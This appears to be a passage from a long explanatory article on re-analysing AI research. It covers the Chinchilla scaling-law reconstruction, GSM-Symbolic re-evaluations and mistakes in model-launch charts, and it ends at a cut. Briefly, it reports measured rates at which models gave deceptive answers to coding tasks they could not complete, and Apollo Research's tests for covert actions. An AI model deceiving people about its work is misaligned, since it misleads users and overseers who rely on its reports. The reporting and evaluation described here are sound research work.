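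(10^11)^(0.2849 − 0.28) = (10^11)^0.0049 ≈ 1.13

At 10^11 tokens, rounding β raises the data term by 13%, from 0.302 to 0.342. That increase of 0.04 is four times the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read the loss from a dot's colour. For a model with a billion parameters, rounding α and E lowers the prediction by about 0.01, so it is still about 0.03 too high. Errors in reading the colours also do less harm because they go in both directions and partly cancel over 240 runs, while a rounded exponent shifts the data term the same way in every run. With a third decimal in β, the error in the data term at 10^11 tokens would have been at most 0.004.

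Besiroglu and colleagues used the log-likelihood to measure how well each set of parameters fitted the recovered runs. The printed parameters scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the new fit 880, where higher is better. Rounding therefore caused 87% of the gap between the printed parameters and the new fit. The remaining 42 points were far too many to be due to chance.

These scores understate the harm from the early stop, because developers use the formula to plan models larger than any in the data. Solving it for the best model size gives

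N = G(C/6)^a, where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

With the amount of computing used for Gopher and Chinchilla, 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the three sets of parameters give these recommendations:

| Parameters | α | β | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original fit, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
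| New fit from the figure | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Besiroglu and colleagues give a ratio of about 70 for the original fit, which lies between the first two rows. The early stop explains why the unrounded original fit gives a best size of 40 billion parameters instead of 72 billion, and rounding lowers this further, to 32 billion. The original paper gives 40 billion for this method, so a careful reader could have noticed that the printed exponents did not reproduce it. The new fit nearly matches Chinchilla's actual 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so the paper's main advice was sound even though the equation meant to support it was wrong.

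Many researchers had used the equation anyway, because it predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text, including small models trained for an unusually long time. In a summary for Epoch AI, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that used the published values to calculate the cost of running models and the carbon footprint of training. They also list a popular essay about running out of training data and several of Epoch AI's own papers.

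The rounded exponents are still in use. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates training runs with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and gives the exponent for the growth of training text as 0.548387. The unrounded values give 0.5435, so only the first two of the six decimal places are correct for the original fit. This does little harm in the study, which tests a fitting method on simulated data. A developer who used the exponent to decide how much text to train on would be worse off, because the new fit gives 0.487.

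### The axis without tick marks

The weakest step in the reconstruction was the assumption about the vertical axis labels. Derek Jones checked it in the blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (The Shape of Code, 2024). Jones read the coordinates directly from the PDF, without converting it to SVG. The reference points for the vertical axis were the top edge of the plot, at 100 billion parameters, and a dashed line labelled 40B.

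The compute values agreed with the earlier reconstruction to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. Jones concluded that Besiroglu and colleagues had misjudged the height of the labels, and wrote to two of the researchers. Besiroglu replied that the line labelled 40B was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. Jones then compared the plot with the adjacent one, which has model size on the horizontal axis, and got 39.554 billion for that line.

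The coordinates in the original code support this answer. Each tenfold step in model size covers 97.418 units, and the line is 39.241 units below the 100-billion mark. Its value is therefore 100 × 10^(−39.241/97.418), or 39.55 billion. If the line were at exactly 40 billion, each tenfold step would cover 98.61 units. The two scales differ by 1% at the line, but the difference grows further down the axis, to 9% for a model with 100 million parameters.

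Jones nevertheless presents a "corrected" fit that puts the line at exactly 40 billion. Since Jones accepts 39.554 billion in the same post, the first reconstruction's scale is probably right, and the apparent calibration error came from a rounded label. The fit is still a useful test of how much an error of this size would matter. The exponents stayed at 0.35 and 0.37 to two decimals, and A rose from 514.0 to 548.5, well within its standard error of more than 100.

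### A second figure

Sun and Xiao, whose work on the precision of vector files was discussed earlier, avoided both the colour scale and the missing tick marks by decoding a different figure from the same paper. It plots loss on a linear axis and model size on a labelled logarithmic axis. Colour still represents the amount of computing, but the legend lists all nine amounts, so a reader only has to tell nine colours apart.

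Their program recovered 115 runs automatically. When they fitted the formula and bootstrapped it, a was again about 0.50, and its interval was about 0.045 wide, compared with 0.046 from the first figure. One could reasonably object that errors in reading the colours might have affected the first fit, because rounding to the nearest colour could change a loss by almost 0.2%, and the fitting method reduces the influence of any run whose loss differs from the prediction by more than 0.1%. The similar result from the second figure, which avoids these errors, answers that objection.

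Sun and Xiao also produced an interval as narrow as the published one by starting each bootstrap refit from the finished fit, a common shortcut, instead of fitting each selection independently. More than one mistake can therefore make an interval too narrow, and without Borgeaud's explanation, outsiders could only have guessed which one the team had made.

Both figures show runs from the same experiments, so their agreement supports the re-analysis but is not new evidence about whether the scaling law holds elsewhere. Replications with new models are better evidence for that. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 scaling law on two datasets and identified three reasons why it differed from Chinchilla's, including how the 2020 study counted the computation in a model's last layer. After correcting for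 all three, they got results in excellent agreement with those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

### How much error the advice can tolerate

The original paper also contains a table that lists the sizes of 50 models along with their designs, such as the number and width of their layers. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, calculated each model's size from its design with a standard formula. The result differed from the printed size for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. When they changed one factor in the formula from 4 to 5, the results matched the printed sizes for 44 of the 50. The table doesn't show which sizes Hoffmann and colleagues used in their fits.

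Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with the printed model sizes and with both sets of calculated sizes. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the sizes in several ways. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant across computing budgets. Adding a constant to every size, or stretching the range between small and large models, made the ratio rise or fall with the budget. They concluded that the main results hold despite sizeable errors.

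Schaeffer and colleagues' test of a stretched range also applies to the disagreement about the vertical axis. Jones's scale compresses the range of model sizes by 1.2%. According to the relation found in that test, this would raise α by about 1.2%, from 0.348 to 0.352, an increase of roughly a fifth of its standard error.

All of these fits assume that the formula has the right form. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta with 134 training runs of their own and 404 from another team. The formula was accurate for most combinations of size and text, but was off by several percent for models that were very large or very small relative to their training text. They proposed a version that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

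L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This reduced the average prediction error from 5.17% to 0.70% for three models well beyond the range of their own runs. For the largest models in the other team's data, the error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%.

The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded were also very large models trained on very little text. Their high losses might come from failed training or from a weakness in the formula. A reader who has only the figure can't tell which, because it doesn't show how the training went.

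### The original data

Hoffmann and colleagues seem never to have released the runs as a table or file. As of June 2026, the public record of their preprint listed only the original version from March 2022, with no correction to the equation. Sun and Xiao described the figure they decoded as the only public record of its runs.

Researchers now use the reconstruction in place of the missing data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), for example, calls the 245 recovered points "the raw Chinchilla data" and uses them to compare the formula with more flexible methods. The points are probably accurate enough for that comparison. But calling them raw data hides the colour rounding, the assumption about the labels and the absence of at least 155 runs, and later users may not know that the points were measured from a plot.

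Outsiders could find the error only because the figure happened to be a vector graphic and the unrounded parameters happened to survive in comments that readers would not normally see. The re-analysis also needed people who could write a program to parse the file and fit a difficult formula, and it appeared two years after the original paper. If the paper had included a file of three numbers per run, anyone able to fit the formula could have checked the result in 2022, using all of the runs.

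Czech and colleagues have since used the same method to recover data from a figure in the Llama 3 report. To check their reconstruction, they calculated an exponent printed in the report as 0.537 and got 0.5368. From the recovered runs, they estimated that the report's method of choosing a model size, one of the two direct methods from the Chinchilla paper, would lead to using about 60% more training text than fitting the full formula would. For a model on the scale of the largest Llama 3, this would waste 6.5% of the computing, worth about $1.4 million.

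Such work would be unnecessary if scaling-law papers included their data, but most do not. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) examined 51 of these papers and found that only 17 provided either the models' scores or the saved models from which a reader could calculate them.

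## The GSM-Symbolic benchmark, re-analysed from tables and histograms

Critics of GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical reasoning, could start from a printed table of average scores, whereas the Chinchilla re-analysis had to start from a figure. But the range of scores behind each average appeared mostly in histograms, and results for individual questions were missing. Outsiders could therefore check some of the study's claims within weeks, but could not check others until researchers ran the models again in 2026.

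### The original study

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models reason or only match patterns from their training data. They started from GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems so widely used that some of its questions may be in training data. They picked 100 of its 1,319 test questions at random and turned each into a template by replacing names and numbers with variables. They then generated 50 versions of each template, giving 50 sets of 100 questions.

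The team tested 25 models. Most scored lower on the generated questions than on the 100 originals. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 88.0% to an average of 82.1%. Scores also varied between the generated sets, and they fell further when the team added clauses that made the questions harder.

The largest drops, up to 65.7 percentage points, came from a variant called NoOp, which added an irrelevant clause to each question. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Two models subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported finding no formal reasoning in language models. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

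### What the table made possible

*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, November 2024) re-analysed the published numbers. An appendix table gave all 25 models' scores on the 100 original questions, which was enough to calculate a Wilson interval for each model. Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 correctly, giving an interval of 80.2% to 93.0%, which includes its 82.1% score on the generated questions.

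They also tested each model's change in accuracy with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a large gap would be if the model were equally accurate on both kinds of question. Three models (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1) did significantly worse on the generated questions, and Llama3-8b did significantly better. The other 21 showed no significant change.

In the 2025 conference version, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported their own tests, with p-values below 0.001 for most of the models shown. The two teams used the same scores but differed on whether the score on the original questions was subject to chance. Gemma2-9b-it scored 87.0% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the generated sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points between sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the 87.0% as exact, so the only uncertainty was in the average over the 50 generated sets.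 Its standard error is 3.0/√50, or 0.42 points, which makes the gap of 7.9 points 19 standard errors. Ivanova and colleagues treated the 100 originals as a random sample of questions, unrelated to the generated ones. The standard error is then about 4.1 points, and the gap is 1.9 standard errors.

Neither test accounts for the fact that both kinds of question come from the same 100 templates. The table allows a better test, because the standard deviation between sets measures how much a score varies when only the names and numbers change. If the originals were no easier than the generated versions, they would be like a 51st set, and their score would usually fall within about two standard deviations of the average. Gemma2-9b-it's score on the originals is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which is significant.

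### Duplicated rows

The table also contains what looks like a copying error. Five pairs of rows, each for a base model and the version later trained to follow instructions, have the same average and standard deviation on the generated questions, to the last printed digit. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely five times. In 2026, another team ran the same models again, and the base models' results were very different:

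| Model | Original study: originals → generated | 2026 re-evaluation: originals → generated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 61.0% → 74.6% | 55.0% → 47.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% → 74.6% | 77.0% → 69.9% |
| Gemma-7b | 50.0% → 25.6% | 48.0% → 47.7% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 33.0% → 25.6% | 31.0% → 22.8% |

The instruction-tuned models' scores are similar in both studies, so the original table probably repeats the instruction-tuned results in the base models' rows. This affects the re-analysis because two of the four significant changes that Ivanova and colleagues found were for base models, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b. Without the five doubtful rows, the test that treats the original questions as a 51st set shows a significant decline in 6 of the remaining 20 models and a significant rise in none.

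A reader can also use the table to check the study's chart whose caption states that the performance of all the models drops. The values printed above the bars match the table only if one subtracts each model's GSM-Symbolic average from its score on all 1,319 GSM8K questions, not from its score on the 100 originals. Phi-3.5-mini then drops by 2.8 points instead of 5.9, and o1-mini drops by 0.6 points instead of rising by 1.5. The chart also leaves out three of the 25 models, including Llama3-8b, the only one whose average in the table is higher than its full GSM8K score.

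### What the histograms left out

Mirzadeh and colleagues considered any variation in scores between sets noteworthy. Their text gives the gap between the best and worst set for only two models, more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Ivanova and colleagues had to estimate the other ranges from histograms, which cover 12 of the 25 models in the conference version.

They concluded that the ranges fell well within the Wilson intervals. This is true of Llama3-8b-instruct, whose scores ranged from about 69% to 81%, with an interval from 64.6% to 81.6%. GPT-4o's scores ranged from about 91% to 98%, but its interval ends at 97.8%. The range fits if GPT-4o's best set had 97 correct answers, but narrowly exceeds the interval if that set had 98. Readers could have checked this if the 50 scores had been listed.

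If a model has an 82.1% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score across sets is √(0.821 × 0.179/100), or 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 17 points apart. Phi-3.5-mini's range of 15 points is therefore unsurprising.

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the observed variation tended to be smaller than this calculation predicts. They suspected that answers to versions of the same template were correlated, for example because a model gets nearly every version of an easy template right. They couldn't model this without results for each template, so they assumed the same probability of success for every question.

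They also argued that the study's finding that scores vary more on harder questions follows automatically from lower accuracy, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%. From the table, this seems to be only part of the explanation. On the hardest variant, Gemma2-9b-it averaged 41.8% with a standard deviation of 6.0 points. If answers to 100 questions vary independently, the standard deviation can't be above 4.9 points, apart from sampling error. Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation was 6.3 points, also above its limit of 5.0. Smaller sets would explain both figures, but the paper gives 100 questions per set for every variant. A list of scores could settle this too, because every score would be an even percentage if the sets had only 50 questions.

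### The reply

In a revision of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and write that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. But they reject the idea that each answer is a random event with a fixed probability of success. In their view, someone who truly understands a grade-school question can answer practically every version of it, so an ideal reasoner's score would not vary between sets.

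The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues divide a word problem into two steps, translating the text into operations and carrying them out, and count only the first as reasoning. By this standard, a model that sets up every sum correctly but sometimes adds wrongly is still a good reasoner.

One result supports the reply. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, which doesn't make a sum harder, Gemma2-9b-it's scores still had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. But the model's average was 88.6%, slightly above its score on the original questions. Its average was 83.1% with only new numbers and 79.1% with both changes. The decline therefore seems to depend on the numbers, either because the new ones were harder or because the model had memorised the old ones.

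### Harder numbers

Ivanova and colleagues found a problem in the one template that the paper shows in full. In the original question, Sophie buys her nephew a tube of bouncy balls, bringing his total to 62 toys, and the answer is 14 balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original question, and its arithmetic is harder.

To estimate the effect, they tested two models on simple additions and calculated how accuracy depends on the number of digits and carries. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three operations in the question right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's measured decline of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

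These estimates cover a single template, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have evidence that arithmetic matters less than they suggest. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's responses and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the generated questions. Over three steps, that difference would lower accuracy by less than 2 points, but the model's score fell by 7.9 points.

### Running the models again

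In May 2026, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models whose weights are public. Since they had the result for every question, they could use a mixed model, a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β + γG + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, G is 1 for a generated question and 0 for an original, and u is how easy the template is. The test is whether γ, the effect of using a generated version, differs from zero. The estimated differences in difficulty between templates were large. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds of a correct answer on a template one standard deviation easier than average were about 18 times the odds on an average template. The assumption that all questions have the same chance of a correct answer was therefore far from true.

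In an earlier abstract, half of the models changed significantly. In the latest version, 8 of 20 did, and all 8 declined. Testing 20 models at the 5% level should produce about one significant result by chance, and after a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's decline, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remains significant.

A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a 5-point drop reliably. In the new runs, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the generated questions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Ivanova and colleagues had found a similar pattern in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024), where they tested two groups of seven fairly independent models and got p-values of 0.047 and 0.078. The evidence that the generated questions are somewhat harder overall is stronger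 than the evidence that any particular model did worse on them. But the overall evidence is weaker than 19 out of 20 suggests, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the generated questions contain larger integers than the original ones. The share of integers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight declines were no longer significant.

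Długosz and colleagues then asked eight models to write a short Python program for each question instead of working out the answer in words. Phi-2 now scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the generated questions, so its 20-point decline had disappeared. This suggests that Phi-2 could usually set up the problem but had trouble with the calculation. Two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, declined only with the original prompt, and larger numbers had little effect on them. The researchers found no better explanation for these two declines than patterns learned in training.

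### Irrelevant clauses

The first re-analysis supported the NoOp result. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on NoOp than on the originals. For both groups of seven models, the p-value was 0.016, the lowest their test can produce for a group that size.

Another objection is that some of the added clauses may be relevant. Apple released the main GSM-Symbolic questions but not the NoOp ones, so a re-run in March 2026 had to use new clauses. Claude Opus 4.6 added one to each of 1,000 generated questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable person might take the clause into account, and classified only 117 of the 945 (12%) as irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses mentioned that an item had cost €12 the month before, which leaves two possible prices.

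The re-run tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of questions, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o lost 32 points. On the 117 selected questions, it dropped by at most 2 points, and no drop was statistically significant. GPT-4o was in both studies, so progress since 2024 can't explain the difference.

But with only 117 questions, the standard error for a model that scores 95% is about 2 points, so the re-run rules out a drop of 32 points but not one of 3 or 4. When a second model judged the clauses, it kept 36% of them, and the two judges often disagreed, but the drops were not statistically significant with either selection. Language models may also be more likely to call a clause irrelevant if they easily ignore it, which would make the selected questions too easy. At least some of Apple's clauses, such as the one about small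 kiwis, do seem irrelevant.

Irrelevant material can still distract newer models in other tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models used more tokens and became less accurate as the irrelevant material became more similar to the question.

### Which disputes needed new experiments

Several of these disputes lasted for months or years only because the data were missing. Mirzadeh and colleagues had already run the models and marked the answers, so they could have released item-level results without further experiments.

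| Question | What could have answered it |
|---|---|
| How far apart were the best and worst sets? | The 50 scores for each model |
| Did base models really get the same scores as instruction-tuned ones? | Item-level results for both |
| Which models did worse on the generated questions? | Results for each template |
| Were the generated numbers larger? | The generated questions, which Apple later released |
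| How much of the NoOp drop came from ambiguous clauses? | The NoOp questions with item-level results |
| Would a model do better if it wrote a program? | New runs with a different prompt |
| Are newer models still misled? | New runs with those models |

With the NoOp questions and results, a critic could have removed the ambiguous questions and recalculated every model's score without running any model. The critic could also have used the stored responses to count each model's arithmetic errors, which the paper reports in detail only for Gemma2-9b-it.

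More detail about the setup would also have helped. Długosz and colleagues' scores differed from the original ones by up to 27 points. They suspected that the model versions were different, since the original study didn't specify exactly which ones it used. The largest differences are in the duplicated rows, where copying is a more likely cause, but some other models' scores still differ by around 10 points.

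Neither fuller reporting nor new runs can establish whether a model's training data included the GSM8K questions. Only the developers have the data needed to check that directly.

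## Errors and omissions in the charts that announce AI models

More people see the charts in a company's launch announcement than read a paper like the GSM-Symbolic study. Some of those charts have contained plain mistakes, and others were accurate but omitted a condition that changed what the numbers meant.

Like case reports in medicine, the known examples show that a type of fault occurs and how people discovered it, but not how common it is. Critics look hardest at the best-known companies, nobody counts the charts without faults, and people may never notice a wrong number that matches its bar. Epoch AI's comparison of published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own was more systematic, but Epoch AI notes that it covered only one benchmark and one model per developer.

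### Bars and labels in the GPT-5 launch

One chart in OpenAI's August 2025 livestream introducing GPT-5 compared models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. FlowingData, a website about data visualisation, pointed out that the bar for OpenAI's earlier model o3, labelled 69.1%, was exactly as tall as GPT-4o's, labelled 30.8%, and shorter than the bar for the lower of GPT-5's two scores, labelled 52.8%.

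Another chart showed how often models gave deceptive answers to coding tasks they could not complete. The labels were 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but o3's bar was roughly three times as tall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*.

When a bar and its label disagree, a viewer needs other evidence to tell which is wrong. The bars were wrong in the coding chart, since a table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the same 69.1% for o3 as the label. The deception chart instead had a wrong label for GPT-5. OpenAI's corrected chart gives GPT-5 a rate of 16.5%, and a table in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.47 for o3. The o3 rate of 47.4% is 2.9 times 16.5%, which matches the original bars. A careful viewer could have suspected the label during the livestream, because two other bars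 on the same slide, for 9% and 86.7%, were in the right proportion.

Viewers noticed both mistakes because the charts showed each value twice, as a height and as a number. Without the printed values, the coding chart would have made o3 look no better than GPT-4o, and viewers could not have detected the mistake from the picture. The deception chart would have been correct without its labels. A table of the printed values would have given the right coding scores, but its 50.0% would have made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than o3.

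Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode "a mega chart screwup". OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post but left the originals in the recording, as Futurism's *Off the Charts* noted. Commentators wondered whether GPT-5 had drawn the charts, but offered no evidence.

### The 23 missing coding problems

According to a note accompanying the corrected coding chart, OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, just above the 74.5% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and some observers asked whether OpenAI had left out the other 23 problems to get ahead.

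The omission could matter. GPT-5's score on the full set would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing problems and about 76.1% if it had solved them all. It would have needed to solve at least 16 of them to stay above 74.5%. Even without the omission, a 0.4-point lead would not have been strong evidence that GPT-5 was better, since the standard error of a score of 74.9% on 477 items is about 2 points.

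OpenAI said it used the 477 problems in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) because they were a fixed subset it had validated on its own infrastructure. It had also used 477 problems for o3 and o4-mini, months before Claude Opus 4.1 came out, so it is unlikely to have chosen the number to beat that model.

In its post for developers, OpenAI also listed all 23 problems by name, so anyone with item-level results for another model can recalculate that model's score on the same 477 problems. OpenAI disclosed that it gave GPT-5 a short instruction to verify its solutions thoroughly, but did not give it to o3, because the instruction had not helped that model.

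The notes don't give the number of runs. A single run on 477 problems can produce 74.8% (357 correct) or 75.1% (358 correct), but not 74.9%, so the score is presumably an average over at least two runs. The same reasoning applies to o3's 69.1%.

### Majority voting in the Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced Grok 3 with a chart of scores on the mathematics competition AIME 2025. The launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% with "cons@64" but does not explain the term. It is short for "consensus at 64", which means that the model answers each problem 64 times and the evaluator marks only the most common answer.

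Voting can greatly raise a score. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a problem in 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers. A single attempt earns 0.4 points on average, but the right answer will almost always win the vote. Voting can also lower a score if the model keeps making the same mistake.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores on both measures. The score for o3-mini-high, OpenAI's model in the comparison, came from MathArena, a site that tests models on mathematics competitions.

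| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in the chart |

On single attempts, o3-mini-high scored higher than both Grok models. They beat it only when their majority-vote scores are compared with its single-attempt score. According to the blog Kowatek, OpenAI employees complained that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's own cons@64 score. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusations "completely wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used". That is a reasonable defence of voting, but it does not provide the missing score.

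xAI had not hidden the single-attempt scores. It drew the part of each Grok bar that came from voting in a lighter colour, which an OpenAI employee pointed out to other readers, according to Java Tech Enthusiast, in *Grok‑3 Evaluation Controversy and Community Reactions*. Even so, a specialist newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Grok 3 Scales Up*, attributed some of the results to an "unspecified amount of additional compute". A sentence under the chart explaining the two shades would have prevented this.

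It is also unclear how xAI calculated Grok 3 mini's voting score of 90.8%. With one vote on each of AIME's 30 problems, a model can score 90.0% or 93.3% but nothing in between, so xAI must have averaged several rounds of voting or given partial credit for ties. The lead of o3-mini-high on single attempts was also uncertain, because with only 30 problems the standard error of a score of 86.6% can be as large as 6 points.

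### Several scores for o3

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, other models solved less than 2% of the problems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power for each problem. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

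At least three things had changed between the two results. OpenAI had probably used more computing power for the 25%, Epoch AI had tested the released model on an updated set of problems, and the released model was different. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model for cost and speed, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Because OpenAI had not stated how much computing power it had used for the 25%, outsiders could not work out how much each change contributed to the difference between the scores.

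OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025). A reader of the full results could therefore have expected about 10%, but most people heard only the 25% figure.

In August 2025, OpenAI published a third figure for o3 in a post for developers, 15.8% on FrontierMath with access to Python. The same table listed GPT-5, the company's new flagship model, at 26.3%. If the problem sets were comparable, GPT-5 had only just reached the score that OpenAI had announced for o3 eight months earlier.

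The December preview of o3 did better than the released version on ARC-AGI as well as on FrontierMath. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of abstract reasoning tests, found that the released o3 scored significantly lower, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported.

Another missing detail was that OpenAI had paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of this only after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not communicated clearly enough. The funding does not seem to have made Epoch AI lenient, since its own score for o3 was less than half the one OpenAI had advertised.

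### Replacing a chart after publication

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, 2026, its post included a chart of cost against performance on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web. Anthropic replaced the chart the same day. In a dated changelog at the end of the post, it explained that the original chart used a simpler method, which underestimated the model's performance. The new chart used the method in the system card, with a budget of 10 million tokens per task and more ways to use tools.

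In the original chart, Sonnet 5 trailed Opus 4.8, a more expensive Anthropic model. In the new one, the two were roughly level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap* (2026). The maximum on the cost axis also rose from about $10 to $50. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach argued in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that Anthropic should have published both charts, the data behind each and the exact difference in method. Without the old chart and its data, readers had to compare screenshots.

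Anthropic's note does give the date, the reason and the direction of the error. OpenAI provided less when it changed the scores of GPT-6 Astra that September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five metrics had changed within hours and some changed again the next day. The table shows some of the values and those in a September 5 copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1 is an Anthropic model, and Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath.

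| Score | Sept. 3, 2:23 p.m. | Sept. 3, about 5:20 p.m. | Sept. 4 | Sept. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

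Not every change favoured Astra. Two Anthropic models gained almost 2 points each on a health benchmark, and the higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol on software exploits reduced Astra's lead. OpenAI told Forlini that this higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. It also said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance.

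The hallucination rates are unlikely to have changed by chance. Both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their original values, so OpenAI probably switched between two versions of the measurement. Readers can't test this properly. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives hardly any details of the benchmark and omits even the number of items. A change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance with 200 items per measurement, but not with 2,000.

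Nearly all the FrontierMath scores fit a test with 41 problems, on which 36 correct answers make 87.8%, 33 make 80.5% and 32 make 78.0%. The exception is 83.0%, since 34 out of 41 is 82.9%. If the test did have 41 problems, Fable 5.1's score fell by four problems.

According to a footnote to OpenAI's table, all scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how long the model reasons. Taking the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward. If a model were equally accurate at five effort levels, and chance moved each score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be 2.3 points too high on average. Publishing the score at every level would avoid this bias.

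Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model version, settings and grading often shift in the last days before a launch. He proposed that companies report what has changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already does something similar by opening with a dated change log. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, went further after the GPT-5 launch. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports slightly lower deception rates than the system card and explains that the difference comes from a stricter definition of a covert action in one of its 24 test environments. It also withdraws Apollo's earlier interpretation of a correlation in the data.

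### Two harnesses in one row

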